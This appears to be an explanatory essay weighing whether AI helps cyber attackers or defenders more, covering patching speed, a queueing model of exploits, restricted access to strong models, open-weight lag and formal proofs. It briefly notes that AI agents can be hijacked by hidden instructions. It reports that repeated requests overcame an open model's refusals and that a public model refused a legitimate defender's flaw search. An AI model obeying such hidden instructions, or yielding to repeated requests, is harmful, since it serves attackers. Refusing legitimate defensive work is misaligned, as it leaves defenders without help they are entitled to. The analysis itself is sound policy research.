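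Schneier thinks AI could speed up the installation of patches by testing each one on a simulated copy of the owner's system. More ambitiously, AI agents on a network could find and patch flaws without waiting for the software's maker. Software licences would have to change first, because makers now control when patches appear. The agents would also become targets, since attackers can manipulate AI systems with hidden instructions. Schneier isn't sure anyone will ever solve this problem.

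Finally, defenders might run out of old flaws to fix. Chauvin's forecast depends heavily on this. Schneier expects the last flaws to be subtle and therefore valuable, so attackers would hoard them as intelligence agencies do today. But defenders can benefit long before they find every flaw. Song's group argues that as flaws become harder to find, many attacks will cost more than they earn. Criminals looking for a quick profit would give up sooner than a government that wants a particular secret, but they could also turn to stolen passwords and deception, which need no software flaw.

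Chauvin is optimistic only about flaws and exploits. Breaking into a live network also takes patient work, such as moving from one computer to the next, and Chauvin expects AI to help attackers with this for a long time. This could raise what cybercrime costs vulnerable people at least tenfold.

### The case for offence

The paper from Song's group gives one of the fullest versions of this case. It argues that attackers can use AI that is still too unreliable for defenders, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender has to stop every attempt. If an AI attack fails, the attacker can easily run it again. A defensive system that raises a false alarm may shut down something the owner needs, and one that misses an attack leaves the owner exposed.

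This suits attacks on many targets at once. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which an attacker ran hundreds of AI agents against newly published flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The agents took control of their first real machine in under four hours, and the campaign reached at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

The argument is weaker for an attack on one well-run company, where the intruder usually has to take many steps and staff may notice any of them. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending that network, and on a real one the seven failed attempts might have alerted the defenders.

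*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the two sides more directly by having AI agents attack and defend servers at the same time, in a contest that also rewarded them for keeping their own services running. Attackers and defenders did about equally well. But defenders in such a contest can change their servers without waiting for a release or a maintenance window. The result suggests that AI is not inherently better at attack, and that much of the attackers' advantage comes from slow patching. The paper calls for further tests with realistic delays.

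Attackers also benefit because an exploit is easier to check than a patch. They can leave an AI system to work alone until an exploit succeeds, while defenders need people to review its patches. Song's group made this argument in April 2025, when AI-written patches were mostly experimental. These patches have improved a great deal since, but many still fail strict checks.

Old systems that nobody patches are the hardest problem for the argument that AI favours defence, since each fix for newer systems may reveal a flaw that remains in the old ones. As a fallback, Schneier suggests an AI filter that blocks attacks before they reach the old program. This would help, but an owner who neglects patches may not buy or run a filter either. Murphy and Stone object more broadly that most reasoning about the balance between offence and defence assumes defenders will invest in defence, and many companies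 don't.

AI also writes much of the new code. In April 2026, Schneier called AI-written instant software "generally filled with vulnerabilities", and Lohn, quoted by Murphy and Stone, expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Whether this helps attackers depends on how many flaws developers catch before release. Suppose AI leads to four times as much new code, with the same number of flaws per line. If developers start catching 75% of the flaws they would previously have missed, users receive the same number of flaws as before. At 50% they receive twice as many, and at 90% they receive 60% fewer.

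Chauvin argues that attackers have had more flaws than they had time to exploit. About 4,000 of the flaws published in 2025 had a critical rating, while CISA added around 240 flaws to its list of exploited ones, a ratio of about 17 to 1. Chauvin expects that, with AI, attackers will exploit every flaw they can. This is probably an overstatement, because many critical flaws are in products that few attackers care about. The increase so far is also much smaller than 17-fold. VulnCheck's monthly count of newly exploited flaws rose 1.8 times from 2025 to 2026.

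### What happens when AI speeds up both sides

Even if AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, successful exploits can become more frequent. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) shows that when attack and defence both run four times as fast, the expected size of the attack surface stays the same, but the number of successful exploits per unit of time rises from 2.06 to 8.24.

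Cosandal and colleagues built a later model in which attackers also attract one another, for example because others copy a successful attack. It has six basic quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws | How many flaws appear per unit of time | 0.80 |
| Discovery | How fast defenders find a given flaw | 0.25 |
| Patching | How many flaws defenders can patch per unit of time | 1.00 |
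| Attraction | How fast each active attacker draws in another | 0.40 |
| Independent arrival | How fast attackers come to a flaw on their own | 0.40 |
| Exploitation | How fast each attacker exploits the flaw and then leaves | 0.25 |

Two differences between these rates matter most. Attacker growth is the attraction rate minus the exploitation rate, here 0.15. The effective patching rate is the patching rate minus the rate of new flaws, here 0.20, and it measures defenders' spare capacity, which determines how long a flaw waits to be patched.

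The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the attacker growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. While a flaw stays open, the number of attackers multiplies. The share of flaws still open shrinks over time, eventually at the slower of the discovery and patching rates. If attackers multiply faster than that share shrinks, the few flaws that stay open longest attract so many attackers that the average is infinite, even though most flaws may have few exploits or none.

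For attacker growth *k*, discovery *d*, effective patching *m*, independent arrival *a* and exploitation *e*, the average is

(*e* × *a* / *k*) × [(*g* − 1)/*k* − 1/*m* − 1/*d*], where *g* = *d* × *m* / [(*d* − *k*) × (*m* − *k*)].

With the starting values, *g* is 10 and the average is 34 exploits per flaw. Cosandal and colleagues then doubled both sides' abilities. The last two rows below apply their formula to other cases:

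| AI's effect | Attacker growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides twice as fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Unlimited |
| Only defenders twice as fast | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.9 |
| Attackers twice as fast, defenders three times | 0.55 | 0.75 | 2.20 | 2 |

When both sides double, patching no longer holds defenders back. Their spare patching capacity rises sixfold, because they patch twice as fast while new flaws appear at the old rate. But discovery only doubles, to 0.50, and attacker growth, at 0.55, overtakes it. Patching even faster would not help, because defenders can't patch flaws they haven't found.

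Whether equal acceleration is disastrous in this example depends on which rates AI leaves unchanged. Attacker growth more than triples because attackers attract each other twice as fast but take as long as before to exploit a flaw and leave. If exploitation also became twice as fast, attacker growth would be 0.30 and the average would fall to about 7, since each attacker would have less time to draw in others. If new flaws also appeared twice as fast, all six rates would have doubled, and the average would be 34 again, with twice as many flaws.

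Real attackers also run out of targets or lose interest. Cosandal and colleagues include a second version in which interest fades and the average stays finite. Both versions assume that defenders handle flaws in the order they find them, although real defenders can prioritise those under attack. The model also leaves out that attacks often reveal a zero-day to defenders.

More generally, defenders with a fixed budget do best in the model when their discovery rate equals their effective patching rate. Many open-source projects are far from this balance, since Anthropic's reports have been arriving much faster than maintainers patch the flaws. In the model, such a backlog keeps growing, so more searching alone would do little good. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also treats how fast defenders can fix flaws as the main issue.

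### How long the defenders' head start lasts

AI companies can favour defenders by giving them the strongest models first. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. About 150 more organisations joined on 2 June. Anthropic said in May that no company, including Anthropic, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model to everyone. OpenAI published its own plan for defenders, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, on 14 April. According to Mosk, both companies offer vetted security professionals less restricted versions of their models.

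By November, Anthropic was releasing the same underlying model under two names. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), says Fable is open to everyone and has strong cyber safeguards, while security organisations can apply for Mythos.

The head start ends when attackers get a comparable model without such safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two open-weight models released in 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On long simulated break-ins, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

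If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have had an open equivalent between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Open models seem to be taking longer to catch up at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that this Chinese model was the best open-weight model British and American government institutes had tested, but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also exploited none of the programs in CyberBinGym.

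The head start is shorter for easier work. Open-weight models can already find new bugs in heavily fuzzed programs, and one wrote an exploit for the cohttp library from a vague description. They are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long simulated break-in cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

A head start of six to eight months may be enough for a large company to search its own products and fix what it finds. Open-source projects need longer, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them still had no known patch in November. A head start of any length doesn't help devices that never receive patches.

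### Did the head start reduce attacks?

Mosk compared 13 large American companies and organisations in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms that could not use Anthropic's models. The average Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month before the launch, and that number more than doubled afterwards relative to the Chinese firms. The number of flaws that firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is good evidence that the model helped them find new ones.

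The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch, so the lower share does not show that early access reduced exploitation.

These results count against the fear that publishing so many flaws would immediately lead to many more attacks. They don't yet show that early access prevented any attacks. The whole group has only about four zero-days a month, so a moderate rise or fall might not be visible in the data. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the zero-days they used in mid-2026. The Chinese firms are smaller and follow different disclosure rules, but a comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms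 gave similar results.

The surge in discoveries did not slow the firms' repairs. Mosk checked this using flaws that an outside programme, the Zero Day Initiative, had reported to the firms, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the check covers only flaws that the firms fixed and published. The 13 firms published roughly 470 extra flaws a month. At that rate, publishing the ten thousand serious flaws that Glasswing partners found in the first month would take about 21 months. The real backlog may be smaller, because a company can fix its own online service without publishing anything.

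### Who is left out

Anthropic's terms exclude firms under Chinese or Russian control, such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky. This may keep a dangerous model from hostile governments, but people in many countries use these firms' products. Mosk found that the exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals combine into large networks of infected devices. These networks can attack anyone, so weak security in Chinese cameras is also a problem for American companies.

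*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and warns that this access can be revoked. A country whose defenders depend on one foreign company's model needs a plan for losing access.

Independent researchers were also excluded, which seems to have led some to search other firms' code more. Mosk found that, after the launch, outsiders who had previously searched only Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of the fall may have begun before the launch. Still, the shift suggests that early access for large firms can indirectly help smaller ones.

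Safeguards on public models can hinder legitimate defenders. Madhavapeddy switched to an open-weight model because Claude Fable refused to look for the cohttp flaw. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals work without some of these safeguards, but a volunteer who needs help with one urgent flaw may not have applied in advance. Criminals can switch to open models just as easily. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that repeating the request a few times overcame the refusal.

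The safeguards still make sense for the hardest exploits, where the open models in these tests are far behind. For routine flaws, the safeguards slow defenders down and do little to stop attackers. Wider access to the unrestricted models would help more defenders, but each additional organisation is another place where an attacker could steal or misuse that access.

### Memory-safe languages and machine-checked proofs

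Defenders can also prevent whole classes of flaw. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Python and ordinary Rust, stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The Heartbleed bug leaked data because C let the program copy too much memory. In a memory-safe language, the same mistake would normally have caused an error.

Mosk classed 17.3% of CVEs from January 2024 to September 2026 as memory-safety flaws. Among CVEs in Glasswing firms' products, the share was 36.3%. So even a complete switch to memory-safe languages would leave most published flaws, though it would remove many that AI finds easily. The cohttp flaw, for example, would remain, because cohttp is written in OCaml, which is already memory-safe. Rewriting old programs is also expensive and can add new mistakes.

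Formal verification can cover all inputs within the proof's stated limits, whereas a fuzzer tries only a sample. Someone writes down exactly what a program must or must not do, then constructs a mathematical proof that it complies, and a computer checks every step. This has been very slow work. Song's group notes that verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took tens of years of expert labour, and that each software update may require new proofs.

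AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project turned existing tests into proofs. Where a fuzzer had checked that a function survived many inputs, Claude proved that it survived every input up to a certain size.

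The guarantees have clear limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

- **Code:** The proofs start from 239 fuzzing entry points. They do not cover parts of a library that those tests never reach, and fuzzing often misses large parts.
- **Input size:** They cover inputs under 64 megabytes. Some known flaws appear only with inputs of more than two gigabytes.
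- **Machine:** They apply to code for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux. Most servers and laptops use other processors, for which the compiled code is different.
- **Behaviour:** They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A program can avoid all of these and still pay the same refund twice.

Proofs could nevertheless remove one of the attackers' main advantages, which is that exploits are easier to check than patches. If a patch comes with a proof, a computer can check the proof, and the maintainer no longer has to look for every way the patch might be wrong. Someone still has to make sure the proof covers the right property, which is hard for business logic but fairly easy for memory errors.

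*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names three obstacles: suitable tools may not exist, using them may cost too much, and people may not adopt the verified code. Claude's proofs mainly reduce the cost. The third obstacle is the familiar problem of getting new software installed, because a verified library doesn't protect a router that still runs the old one.

### Why some experts decline to pick a side

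Lohn's review, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists 44 ways in which AI could affect cyber conflict and concludes that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer". Some effects help attackers, some help defenders, and AI leaves other parts of the contest unchanged. One large effect, such as easily produced exploits for machines that nobody patches, could outweigh many small ones, so counting the effects on each side would not show which side gains more.

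The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also leaves the question open, partly because the outcome depends on future decisions about access, research funding and standards.
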